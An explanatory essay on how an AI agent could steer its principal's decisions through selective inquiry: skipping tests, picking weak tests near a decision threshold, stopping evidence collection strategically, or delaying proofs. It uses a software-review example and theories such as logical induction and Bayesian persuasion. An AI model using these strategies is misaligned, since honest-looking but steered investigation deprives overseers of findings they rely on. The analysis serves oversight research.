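# How an AI could steer outcomes by choosing what it investigates

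## Choosing what to compute is a decision

Selective inquiry means choosing what to investigate in order to influence an outcome, rather than to produce findings useful to the person relying on them. It matters for artificial intelligence because people now give AI systems whole investigations, such as reviewing code or gathering the evidence for a decision. A system with its own aims could report everything it found, accurately and with the right degree of confidence, and still steer events toward those aims by choosing what to investigate.

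The principal is the person or body that acts on an agent's answers and whose interests the agent should serve. An inquiry is any computation, test, search or line of reasoning that could change the agent's beliefs, such as running a program or thinking about a problem for another minute.

No real agent can pursue every inquiry open to it. In the classical ideal of rationality, an agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility (the probability-weighted average payoff), given what it has observed. Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that no such agent exists outside trivial environments, because choosing an action requires computation, which takes time. A chess program that is certain to find the right move eventually may need 10<sup>50</sup> times longer than the game allows.

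An agent is limited by its size as well as by time. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) stress in *Embedded Agency* that a real agent is part of the world it reasons about and therefore smaller than it, so it cannot hold a complete model of that world. Even an agent that knew the exact laws and starting conditions of its world could work out only some of the consequences. They call uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs logical uncertainty. For example, someone with a program's full source code may not know whether it will crash, because working that out takes effort even though the code determines the answer. Research on logical uncertainty includes work on logical inductors, which are reasoners whose probabilities for logical claims no efficiently computable trader can exploit.

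So an agent working for a principal controls its inquiries as well as its answers (what it tells her) and its actions (what it does in the world). Standards for good belief apply to the answers, and the most important one here is calibration. An agent is calibrated if, for any probability p, a share p of the claims it gives that probability turn out true. For example, it rains on 30% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain. This definition places no requirement on which questions the agent investigates.

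Economic models of expert advice separate the choice of what to investigate from the choice of what to report. In *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025), a hired expert first picks an experiment, at a cost, and then picks a rule for turning what he learns into a report. Inquiry and action are harder to separate. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), on AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, notes that an agent may have to interact with its environment to obtain an observation, and that one tool can both return information and carry out actions. For example, a reviewer that runs new code on a live server to see whether it fails is both gathering information and acting on the server.

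A language model, an AI system that produces text, does much of its inquiry in a chain of thought, the working it writes out before its answer. Developers shape that working largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule rewards the better attempts, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more frequent.

### The value of a computation

The theory of how an agent should choose its inquiries is older than language models. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace it to the 1960s, when Matheson borrowed from Howard's theory of the value of information and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed the same idea for controlling search in chess. They distinguish an object-level decision, which is what to do in the world, from a metalevel decision, which is what to compute beforehand. In the late 1980s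 and early 1990s the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the metalevel decision its standard form. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, restate it in a formula equivalent to this one:

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b)=\mathbb{E}_{b'\mid c}\Big[\max_{a}\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b']\Big]-\max_{a}\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b]-\mathrm{cost}(c)$$

Here b stands for the agent's present beliefs, c for a computation it might run, b′ for the beliefs it might hold afterwards, a for an action and U(a) for its utility. The first term is the expected value of the best action after the computation, averaged over its possible results. The second is the expected value of the best action now. The value of computation is the first term minus the second, minus the cost of the computation. A computation that could not change the choice of action has no benefit.

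Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (2013) turns the formula into a procedure that keeps running the computation with the highest net value until none has positive value, then acts. Russell tested it on the board game Othello against a standard search program that used the same function to evaluate positions. When the standard program looked six moves ahead, Russell's program won six games to two and examined about 76,000 positions, compared with 4.6 million for the standard program. Eight games is a small sample, but the roughly sixtyfold difference in positions examined came entirely from choosing what to examine.

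Hay and colleagues show that an agent which assumes each computation will be its last tends to stop too early, because it often takes several findings together to change a decision. *Learning to select computations* (2017) therefore sets out a fuller definition of a computation's value: the benefit of running it and then continuing in the best possible way, minus a penalty for the resources used by the whole sequence.

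De Sabbata and colleagues applied the idea to language models by treating a chain of thought as a series of computations. They trained two small open models with a reward equal to how much the chain raised the log-probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty proportional to the chain's length. The larger model then averaged 146 tokens (word fragments) per answer, compared with 215 when the same model was trained with a method that rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy was about the same. Training can therefore change how much a model thinks. In this case the trainers supplied the correct answers and set the length penalty, so the model learned to shorten its reasoning according to their criteria.

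The formula assumes that the same agent computes, acts and collects the utility. If so, an inquiry that uses no resources can't lower the agent's expected utility, because the agent can ignore the result and act as it would have anyway. When one party investigates and another decides, this guarantee holds only for the party that decides.

### A software review

Suppose an AI system reviews a software update before release. From past experience, both the AI and its principal put the chance of a serious fault at 30%. The principal gains 2 if she ships sound code, loses 3 if she ships faulty code, and gets 0 if she does not ship. If p is the chance of a fault, shipping is worth 2(1 − p) − 3p = 2 − 5p to her, so she ships whenever p is at most 40%.

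The reviewer gains 1 whenever the update ships, faulty or not. It could run a free test that always reveals whether the fault is there.

Without the test, the principal ships despite the 30% chance that the code is flawed, and her expected payoff is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. With the test, she ships only if the code is sound, which happens 70% of the time, so her expected payoff is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. The test is therefore worth 0.9 to her. The reviewer gets 1 if the update ships, which is certain without the test but only 70% likely with it. Even if the test is free to run, it lowers the reviewer's expected payoff by 0.3, from 1 to 0.7.

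| | Principal expects | Reviewer expects | Faulty updates shipped per 1,000 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer skips the test and says "30%" | 0.5 | 1.0 | 300 |
| Reviewer runs the test and reports the result | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0 |

If the reviewer skips the test and says "30%", it has told the truth as it knows it. It is also calibrated: over a thousand updates of this kind, about 300 will have the fault. And it has steered the outcome, since 300 faulty updates go out that the principal would have stopped. (The stake does not always favour ignorance. With a prior of 50% she would not ship untested code, and the same reviewer would want the test.)

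In this example, the principal can simply order the test, because there is only one and she knows what it would be worth. On a real task, an agent chooses among many possible inquiries, and the principal has usually delegated the work because she cannot rank them herself. She also cannot easily audit the agent's ranking, since, as Russell and Subramanian observe, deciding what to compute is often harder than the original problem. The question is whether any standard for answers could rule out what the reviewer did and, if none can, what a principal could reward or inspect instead.

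### Lying, withholding and saving effort

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) defines scheming as any deliberate withholding, distortion or strategic shaping of task-relevant information to serve an objective that conflicts with the principal's. The reviewer's conduct counts as "strategic shaping". But the definition covers kinds of conduct that leave very different evidence, and a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

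Lying means asserting what one believes to be false. The reviewer would lie if it ran the test, found the fault and said the code was sound, or if it skipped the test and claimed to have run it. Either lie would leave a false statement on record that someone could in principle check against the facts, whereas "30%" is not a false statement.

Withholding means keeping back something one knows, which differs from lying. *Trilemma* (2026) describes a run in which an AI agent, bound to keep a colleague's reasons confidential, concluded that any explanation it could give would be either false or forbidden, and sent no message. Such silence can give the secret away. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars.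 If she shows low cards and hides high ones, Bob infers that every hidden card is high, so she loses nothing on low cards and a dollar on high ones, an average of 50 cents. If she can commit to never showing a card, Bob's probability stays at one half and she loses only 25 cents.

An Alice who never looked at her card would also lose 25 cents, and she would need no commitment as long as Bob could see that she hadn't looked. Similarly, a reviewer that skips the test doesn't know whether the fault is there, so its choice to skip can't depend on the fault. A principal who fully understood its motives would therefore still be right to believe 30%. Suspicion protects her against a reviewer that hides results, but it doesn't help her judge this particular update, because there are no results to hide.

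*A Theory of Influence*, by the economists Carrillo and Brocas, models one person who decides how much evidence to collect and another, with conflicting preferences, who acts on it. All evidence becomes public as soon as it is collected, so the first person never knows anything the second doesn't, but he still benefits from being able to choose whether to collect more. *Too much information?* (2008), a news article on this research, illustrates the result with a drug company that must publish the findings of every study. If early trials show no short-term side effects, the company can decline to run follow-up trials, because the duty to publish doesn't require it to run them.

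Ordinary economy of effort is the hardest of these to tell apart from selective inquiry, because the behaviour can be identical. If the test cost the principal 1 instead of nothing, its value to her would be 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and a perfectly loyal reviewer would skip it and say "30%". Every bounded agent leaves most inquiries undone, and should. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy runs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation, so at 0.1 per check a loyal reviewer would average at most nine checks on this update. The two reviewers differ in what their choices respond to. If the test is free again, the loyal reviewer runs it and the selective one still does not. If the reviewer is instead paid for blocked updates rather than shipped ones, the selective reviewer wants the free test, while the loyal one behaves as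 before.

This is also why selective inquiry should not be treated as mere laziness. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) lists choices an AI agent makes that its principal can't see, such as which tool to call, how many times to retry and whether to ask the user, and combines them into a single quantity of hidden effort. That simplification suits a model of shirking, but it would miss a reviewer that works hard on every line of inquiry likely to support approving the update and never pursues the one that might lead to its rejection. If the reviewer does every task it takes up well, it need not be sandbagging either, in the sense of deliberately doing worse than it could on a test or task.

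Agents also fail to investigate when they have no strategic reason to avoid it. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) presents 750 decision tasks in which the visible material often points to the wrong action and only active investigation uncovers the decisive evidence. It scores investigation separately from reasoning and from the final decision, so that an agent that reasons well from too little evidence is not mistaken for a competent one. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) planted a command that would return the complete solution to a task, and some agents found the command but never called it. To find out why, the study used a judge model to sort these cases by what the agent did next. The categories ranged from not acknowledging the command, to noticing it without investigating, to rejecting it as a possible trap. In all of these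 cases the agent missed the easy solution, so only its reasoning and later actions could show whether it had decided against investigating the command or had just passed over it.

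## What calibration and non-exploitability leave open

The reviewer that skipped its test gave a calibrated answer, but calibration alone is easy to achieve. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction* that a forecaster whose 80% predictions come true too rarely can repair its record by also announcing 80% for claims it is sure are true. A principal might therefore hold the agent to a stricter standard and hope that standard also rules out selective inquiry.

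One such standard, non-exploitability, treats an agent's probabilities as prices at which the agent must buy and sell bets, and forbids prices that would let a trader make unlimited gains at bounded risk. The idea descends from the "Dutch book" arguments that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti published in the 1930s. Both men argued that beliefs should obey the laws of probability because anyone whose beliefs break them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money.

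No bounded agent can meet the standard in that original form. A bookmaker can win by knowing a logical fact that the agent doesn't, and the laws of probability don't allow for such ignorance. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is, so an agent that obeyed the laws would have to be as sure of the digit as of the sum. Garrabrant and colleagues' theory of logical induction relaxes the standard by considering only traders with limited computing power. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents the theory as one answer to logical uncertainty.

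### The logical induction criterion

The theory starts from a deductive process, which is a growing list of proved sentences. D<sub>n</sub> is the list on day n. Each list is finite and contains everything on the previous day's list. A program must be able to generate the lists, but the definition doesn't limit how long the program takes. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest picturing a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database.

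Each day the agent also sets prices between 0 and 1 for sentences, whether or not they are on the list. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents expresses a probability of 30%. P<sub>n</sub>(φ) is the price of the sentence φ on day n.

A trader is a rule that turns the prices up to day n into orders to buy and sell shares. It is efficiently computable if a program can compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader could profit at any price from a sentence such as "my price today is below 50 cents" by buying it below 50 cents and selling it at 50 cents or above.

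On any given day most sentences are still unsettled, so nobody can say exactly what a trader's shares are worth. The theory therefore values them in every "world" that the proofs so far leave open. A world labels each sentence true or false, respects the meaning of "and", "or" and "not", and makes every sentence in D<sub>n</sub> true. If T<sub>i</sub> is the trader's net purchase on day i, counting the cash it paid, then its possible net worths over all days are

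$$\Big\{\,W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big)\;:\; n\ge 1,\ W \text{ a world consistent with } D_n\Big\}$$

The trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor over the deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose, for example, that the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and its proof appears on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day has spent $4.50 by day 9, which is the most it could ever lose. From day 10 every share it holds is worth a dollar, so it gains 50 cents on each and its total gains grow without limit. A logical inductor therefore could not keep the price at 50 cents forever.

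Valuing shares by worlds also matters for sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if a market paid out only when a sentence was proved, its prices would reflect provability. When shares are valued by worlds, an unprovable sentence can keep a probability above zero, and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1.

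Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their construction merges all the efficiently computable traders into one, giving each a capped budget and a smaller weight than the last. On day n, it finds prices at which the merged trader can gain at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars in any world, so the merged trader's total gain always stays below a dollar. If any individual trader could make unlimited gains, the merged trader could too, so no individual trader can.

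### What a logical inductor learns

This criterion implies many good properties, the most striking of which is that a logical inductor learns patterns ahead of proof. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if a program can quickly write down a sequence of provable sentences, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1, however hard the sentences are to prove. The first might take a day to prove, the second ten days and the third a hundred. If the price kept dropping below 95 cents, for example, a trader could buy a share each time and collect a dollar once the sentence was proved.

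They give the example of the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan. After checking enough of Ramanujan's unproved claims, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before seeing a proof.

The calibration result concerns sentences that the deductive process eventually settles. Suppose infinitely many of them were priced at about 80% on the day in question. If the share of these that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. If it keeps fluctuating, it still returns to about 80% again and again. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a stronger version, which addresses the problem of padding the record with near-certain predictions. Where the frequencies converge, no efficient method of selecting sentences can find a group whose prices are persistently too high or too low.

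A sequence of sentences has no pattern to learn, and is called pseudorandom with frequency p, if every efficient way of selecting sentences from it, including ways that use the market's own prices, picks true ones a fraction p of the time. On such a sequence, the price on day n approaches p. A logical inductor that can't predict distant digits of π will therefore assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular one is a 7, until a computation determines the digit.

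### Choosing the order of the proofs

The logical induction criterion takes the list of proofs as given. A logical inductor exists for every deductive process, so an agent that chooses what to prove and when can meet the criterion whatever it chooses.

Suppose the software review now covers a long series of updates, and the principal must ship or reject update n on day n. Let φ<sub>n</sub> be the sentence "update n has the fault". Suppose that only a long simulation can settle φ<sub>n</sub>, and that the faults are pseudorandom with frequency 30%. The principal checks the list of proved results first and uses the agent's price if the list doesn't settle φ<sub>n</sub>.

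If the agent runs the simulation for each update in time, the result is on the list by day n, so the principal ships only sound code and expects 1.4 per update, as before. If the agent runs every simulation a day later, she sees only a price, which approaches 30%, so she ships everything and expects 0.5. Both schedules are deductive processes, and both have logical inductors. The two agents come to agree about every update, but the second reaches the right answer after the code has gone out. The second agent is calibrated and non-exploitable, yet the principal expects 0.9 less per update with it than with the first, for as long as the series runs.

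The existence theorem also covers an agent that never lists anything relevant to the faults. The calibration result doesn't cover such an agent, because it assumes that proofs eventually settle the sentences. But the reviewer doesn't need to suppress results forever when delaying them by one day is enough to steer the outcome.

The example depends on the simulation being hard. If a program could determine whether update n has the fault in a number of steps polynomial in n, one of the traders could run it. That trader would buy shares in φ<sub>n</sub> when the fault was there, sell them when it wasn't, and profit once the results came out. A logical inductor would therefore have to learn to price such faults correctly by day n, in whatever order the agent ran its tests. Non-exploitability rules out lasting ignorance of facts that take little computation, but the order of proofs matters for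 facts that take more computation than the traders have.

An agent that steers would usually choose its next inquiry by looking at its current probabilities and working out what the principal is about to do, rather than fixing its schedule in advance. This seems circular, because the probabilities depend on the list of proofs, which would now depend on the probabilities.

Choosing which proofs to look for would be circular only if the choice depended on the same day's prices, and a delay of one day avoids this. The construction computes the prices for day n from the lists up to day n and the prices up to day n − 1. An agent can therefore read yesterday's prices, choose which proofs to look for, add what it finds to today's list and then compute today's prices. A program can carry out these steps in order, so the lists still form a deductive process and the existence theorem still applies.

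The reviewer can therefore follow a rule such as this: if yesterday's price for a fault in the next update was 40% or less, postpone the simulation until after the decision, and otherwise run it beforehand. The principal ships untested code only up to 40%, so above that a test can only help the reviewer. The rule gives the reviewer the best outcome available to it on every update, and its probabilities still meet the criterion. (Chosen proofs can do further damage to a Bayesian reasoner that treats them as if nobody had chosen them, but the reviewer doesn't rely on that here.)

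None of this contradicts what Garrabrant and colleagues claim for their theory. They list 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from reasoning about logical facts. One, which they trace to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1967, is the ability to target the claims that matter to a decision and use only as much computation on them as the decision needs. The value of computation measures something close to this. They state that their algorithm lacks the property because it does not "think about what to think about". *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the work, lists this among the theory's clear drawbacks.

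### Whether delay stops mattering

A defender of the standard could reply that the order of proofs matters less over time, because a logical inductor learns patterns before anyone proves the individual cases. Suppose every update that changes a certain module has the fault, but showing this for any one update takes a long simulation. A program can easily write down the sentences "update n has the fault" for those updates, and each one is provable. A logical inductor will therefore come to assign them probabilities near 1 on the day of the decision, even if the agent delays each simulation for years. So the agent can't hide such a pattern forever by postponing the proofs, as long as they eventually appear.

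The reply is right about regular faults but fails for irregular ones, as the theorem about pseudorandom sequences shows. When no efficiently computable test distinguishes the faulty updates from the sound ones, the probability assigned on decision day approaches the base rate of 30% and gets no better. Further experience confirms that about 30% of updates are faulty without showing which ones. The delay then matters as much in the limit as it did early on, and these are the cases where running the simulation is most useful to the principal.

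Even for regular faults, the reply depends on what happens in the limit, while the principal has to make a decision on a particular day. In the theory, learning a pattern "in a timely manner" means that for any margin of error, there is some day after which the prices stay within it. Garrabrant and colleagues stress that the definition sets no bound on how late that day can be.

They also prove that no program can calculate a general deadline. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin and return a day after which the price must be within that margin of 1 if the sentence is provable. One could then test whether a sentence is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and the other, using smaller and smaller margins, for a day past the deadline when the price was still too low. If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price settles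 below 1, so the second search succeeds once the margin is small enough. Either way the procedure ends with the right answer. But no program can decide provability in a theory strong enough to describe computations, so no program can calculate such a deadline.

A logical inductor still meets the criterion if its prices on finitely many days are replaced with any others. This is roughly because a trader that exploited the altered market could be rewritten, with the altered prices stored in its program, to exploit the original one. So if the principal must decide about an update on day 1,000, knowing that her adviser is a logical inductor doesn't help her predict the price it will quote that day.

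An agent also cannot avoid the wait by computing its final probabilities directly. Related work in inductive logic assigns probabilities to sentences to analyse reasoning from evidence. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that, in a language rich enough for arithmetic, various natural proposals for doing this lead to probabilities that no program can compute. The most natural way of weakening the assumptions makes the probabilities definable in arithmetic, but still not computable.

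### Judging decisions by reward

Even if standards for probabilities don't determine which inquiries an AI makes, a standard for decisions might, because running a test is a decision. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) develop such a standard in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. Their agent faces a sequence of decision problems. At each step t it chooses from a finite set of options, states an estimate e<sub>t</sub> of the reward it will get, and then receives a reward r<sub>t</sub> between 0 and 1.

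The theory compares the agent with a set of hypotheses, which might be all the programs that run within some time limit. At each step a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. Two conditions together define a boundedly rational inductive agent. One is that the agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)\ \le\ 0$$

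The other condition covers hypotheses that promise more than the agent's own estimate. If a hypothesis does so only finitely often, the condition requires nothing of the agent. If it does so infinitely often, the agent may keep rejecting it only if it has evidence against it. The agent must have followed the hypothesis's recommendation on some set of occasions M, and the sum of r<sub>t</sub> − h<sub>t</sub> (the reward received minus the reward promised) over those occasions must tend to minus infinity as the rejections continue.

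Each condition is weak without the other. An agent that always estimated zero would never overestimate, whatever it chose, but a hypothesis that reliably delivered the small amount it promised would outbid it forever, and the agent would have no grounds for rejecting that hypothesis. The agent must raise its estimates to match the promises that hold up to satisfy the second condition, and must then earn what it estimates to satisfy the first.

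Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by holding an auction at each step. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The highest bidder determines what the agent does, pays its bid and collects the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of wealth. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance that adds up to infinity over time, so that it can bid again. The total allowance across all hypotheses shrinks to zero per step, which keeps the agent's average overestimate from staying above zero.

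Suppose that at every step the agent can efficiently identify an option that pays at least some known amount. A hypothesis that recommends this option and promises exactly that amount never promises more than the option pays, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. This gives the main guarantee, that in the long run the agent's average reward is at least the average of the known amounts. A similar result holds for options whose payoffs are unpredictable to the agent but have a known average. For instance, when choosing between a remote binary digit of π and a fixed payment, the agent learns to take the digit if the payment is below one half and the payment if it is above.

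This is a theory of action, so it can apply directly to the choice of whether to run a test. Suppose the reviewer can, for each update, either skip the simulation or run it in time and report the result. The outcome then depends on whether the rewards come from the reviewer's payoff or the principal's. Either is a valid reward, since the reviewer's payoff already lies between 0 and 1 and the principal's can be rescaled to that range.

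| Source of the reward | Average reward if it skips the simulation | Average reward if it runs the simulation | What the agent learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's payoff | 1.00 | 0.70 | Skip |
| Principal's payoff, rescaled | 0.70 | 0.88 | Run |

Both agents meet the same definition of rationality. The guarantee makes each better at earning its own reward, so an agent with the reviewer's payoff avoids the simulation more reliably.

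The requirement to try out rival hypotheses does not force the reviewer to keep running simulations, because the theory requires an agent to explore only where exploration might increase its own reward. Skipping always earns the reviewer 1, so a hypothesis that recommends skipping and promises 1 is always accurate. From some point on, the reviewer's estimate must therefore be 1. No hypothesis can promise more than that, so the reviewer never again has to try one that recommends the simulation.

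Using the principal's payoff as the reward removes this conflict. But Oesterheld and colleagues study agents that aim to maximize only their reward at the present step. Such an agent wouldn't learn to run a test that lowered its present reward if the findings helped only with later updates.

Their guarantee also holds only in the long run. They write that a theory that told an agent how best to use ten hours on a particular computer, whatever the problem, "cannot exist". They contrast their approach with the bounded optimality of Russell and his co-authors, in which the designer must find the best program for a given machine. Finding that program is generally hard, whereas the auction works for any list of hypotheses that a program can enumerate. Neither theory supplies the goal. The definition takes the rewards r<sub>t</sub> as given, and whoever sets them determines which inquiries the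 agent learns to make.

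## How far a selected test can move a decision

A reviewer rewarded for releases will learn to choose tests for their effect on the release decision. Its gain from doing so is limited if the principal knows which test it ran and interprets the result correctly.

The limit follows from a rule known as conservation of expected evidence. Take the probabilities one might hold after an inquiry and average them according to how likely each is. The average must equal the probability one holds now. For a claim H and a test with two possible results, E and not E,

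$$P(H)=P(E)\,P(H\mid E)+P(\neg E)\,P(H\mid \neg E)$$

The first term on the right is the chance that H is true and the test comes out E. The second is the chance that H is true and the test doesn't come out E. Together they cover every way for H to be true. So nobody can expect a test to make them more confident in H on average. If one result would raise their confidence, the other must lower it.

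The rule fixes the average of the possible results but not their spread. Many decisions depend only on whether a probability is above or below a threshold, and an agent can choose a test for how it spreads the results around that threshold.

### Spreading the results around a threshold

Suppose the software review has the same payoffs as before, but the chance of a serious fault is now 50%. The principal still ships when that chance is at most 40%. Shipping untested code now has an expected payoff of 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so she never ships without a test. With a perfect test, she ships half the time and has an expected payoff of 1 per update.

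Suppose also that a fault, if there is one, is equally likely to be in any of three modules, and that the reviewer can test as many modules as it likes for free. If it tests only one, then out of 1,000 updates, all 500 sound ones pass, and so do two thirds of the 500 faulty ones, or about 333. The chance of a fault after a pass is therefore 333/833, or 40%, which is just low enough for her to ship.

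| Modules tested | Updates shipped | Faulty updates shipped per 1,000 reviewed | Principal expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| One | 83.3% | 333 | 0 |
| Two | 66.7% | 167 | 0.5 |
| Three | 50% | 0 | 1.0 |

The reviewer gains 1 per release, so it tests one module and stops. The principal gains nothing from the test. When the code fails, she rejects it, as she would have done without the test. When it passes, she gains 2 on 60% of releases and loses 3 on the other 40%, which averages to zero. Yet the reviewer told her exactly what it tested, and its figure of 40% is correct.

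In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow worked out the general theory of such choices. In their main example, a prosecutor must by law report the full outcome of his investigation, but he decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The investigation that wins the most convictions incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% of all defendants are innocent.

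They prove that a sender who is free to design the investigation is constrained only by conservation of expected evidence, which means that some investigation can produce any spread of beliefs that averages to the starting probability. A real reviewer has fewer tests to choose from. For example, if the code had two modules instead of three, testing one would let half the faulty code pass, and the principal would ship 75% of updates instead of 83.3%.

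The best possible result can be read off a graph. Plot the sender's payoff against the listener's belief, then draw the lowest concave curve that never falls below it. (A concave curve is one that never bends upwards.) The height of this curve at the starting belief is the most the sender can expect. If s is the chance that the code is sound, the reviewer's payoff is 0 below s = 0.6 and 1 from there on, so the curve is

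$$V(s)=\min\!\left(\frac{s}{0.6},\,1\right)$$

At s = 0.5 this gives 0.833. At s = 0.7, the starting point of the original example, it gives 1, which the reviewer already had without a test. With the same aim, the reviewer therefore skips the test at s = 0.7 and runs a weak one at s = 0.5.

The reviewer's gain depends on the principal's decision changing abruptly at a threshold. Suppose the principal instead released each update to a share of users equal to her confidence in it, and the reviewer's payoff was proportional to that share. Every test would then give the reviewer the same expected payoff, because no test changes the principal's confidence when averaged over its possible results.

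The theory also assumes that the sender can't alter or hide a result, but Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcomes are the same if the sender publicly chooses how much to learn in private and then decides which verifiable findings to reveal. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) shows that a repeated calibration test can also replace this commitment. The standard model also assumes that the prosecutor knows the judge's starting probability. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops this assumption and looks for investigations that work well even under the least favourable starting probability.

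### Stopping at the right moment

The one-module test depended on the code having a convenient structure, but an agent can get the same result from ordinary checks by choosing when to stop. *Influence through ignorance* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2007) contains the final version of the model described earlier, in which all evidence is public and one person's only choice is whether to collect more.

Suppose the reviewer can freely run any number of checks, and the principal sees every result. Each check comes out clean 60% of the time on sound code and 40% of the time on faulty code. The principal starts out 50% confident that the code is sound. If the first check is clean, her confidence rises to 60%, which is enough for her to ship, so the reviewer stops. If the first check is bad, the reviewer continues until clean results outnumber bad ones by one. Each bad result cancels a clean one, so she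 is then also exactly 60% confident.

With sound code, this always happens eventually. With faulty code, it happens two thirds of the time; otherwise, bad results accumulate and her confidence falls towards zero. So she ships 83.3% of updates, the same share as when the reviewer tested one module in three. Half of all updates ship after one check, and 62% ship within three.

Carrillo and Brocas derive the general formula in their working paper. Suppose the leader, as they call the person who controls the evidence, starts at probability p and stops on reaching either an upper level p<sub>H</sub> or a lower level p<sub>L</sub>. If x is the chance of reaching the upper level first, conservation of expected evidence requires that x·p<sub>H</sub> + (1 − x)·p<sub>L</sub> = p, so

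$$x=\frac{p-p_L}{p_H-p_L}$$

A leader who never gives up sets p<sub>L</sub> close to zero, and x approaches p/p<sub>H</sub>. The accuracy of the individual checks doesn't appear in the formula. More accurate checks get the leader to one of the two levels sooner, but they don't change the odds of which it will be. (The derivation assumes that each check is weak enough not to carry the belief past its target.)

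A reviewer may also stop investigating after the principal's confidence has fallen. Suppose the principal will choose a compromise, such as releasing the update to a small trial group, when her confidence is between 30% and 60%. If her confidence has fallen to 30%, the reviewer can stop there and secure the trial, or continue and risk a rejection. Its chance of getting from 30% to the 60% needed for a full release is 0.3/0.6, or one half. The reviewer will therefore stop if it values a trial more than half as much as a full release. Carrillo and Brocas show that in this case the evidence has no value to the principal, who would have done as well by choosing the trial at the outset.

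As with the skipped test, understanding the leader's motives doesn't help her, because he knows no more about the code than she does. She also wouldn't do better by refusing to look at what he has collected.

### The limit and what it depends on

Choosing a test and choosing when to stop gave the reviewer the same 83.3%, and no combination of the two can do better. Let R be the event that the principal's confidence in a claim H ever reaches q, starting from p. When it does, H must be true with probability at least q. So

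$$p\;\ge\;P(H\text{ and }R)\;=\;P(R)\,P(H\mid R)\;\ge\;P(R)\,q$$

and therefore P(R) is at most p/q. In the software review this is 0.5/0.6, or 83.3%. The same reasoning limits how often the principal will approve faulty code, as the table shows for a starting probability of 50%.

| Confidence the principal requires | Updates that ship, at most | Share of faulty updates that ship, at most |
|---|---|---|
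| 60% | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 55.6% | 11.1% |
| 99% | 50.5% | 1.0% |

A cautious principal will therefore ship few faulty updates, but the reviewer's tests aren't necessarily worth more to her. If her threshold is 99% because she loses 198 on a faulty release and gains 2 on a sound one, the losses from the rare faults exactly cancel her gains. A perfect test would be worth 1 per update to her, as before, and the reviewer's chosen test would be worth nothing. The bound limits how often the reviewer gets its way, but it doesn't limit how much of the value of testing the reviewer can take from her.

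She does better if she can investigate for herself. Suppose she can run a perfect test that lowers her payoff by 0.3. If the code is sound with probability s, shipping at once is worth 5s − 3 and testing first is worth 2s − 0.3, so she ships without testing only when s is at least 90%. The reviewer's best strategy is now to collect evidence until she is 90% confident. She ships 55.6% of updates and expects 0.83 per update, compared with the 0.7 she would get by testing everything herself.

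She never pays for a test, because the reviewer always gives her enough evidence to make one unnecessary. Carrillo and Brocas prove a general version of this result, in which the leader's influence shrinks as the decision-maker's cost of investigating falls, and disappears when that cost reaches zero. Competition has a similar effect. According to a University of Southern California news release, the researchers found that rival sources of information lead each source to release more, and can sometimes remove the influence altogether.

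The bound also assumes that the reviewer and the principal start from the same probabilities. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) covers the case where they don't. If the reviewer thinks the code is 80% likely to be sound and the principal thinks 50%, the reviewer expects the one-module test to succeed 93.3% of the time, while the principal's estimate is still 83.3%. Conservation of expected evidence applies to each person's expectations about their own beliefs, so someone who thinks another person is mistaken can reasonably expect evidence to change that person's mind.

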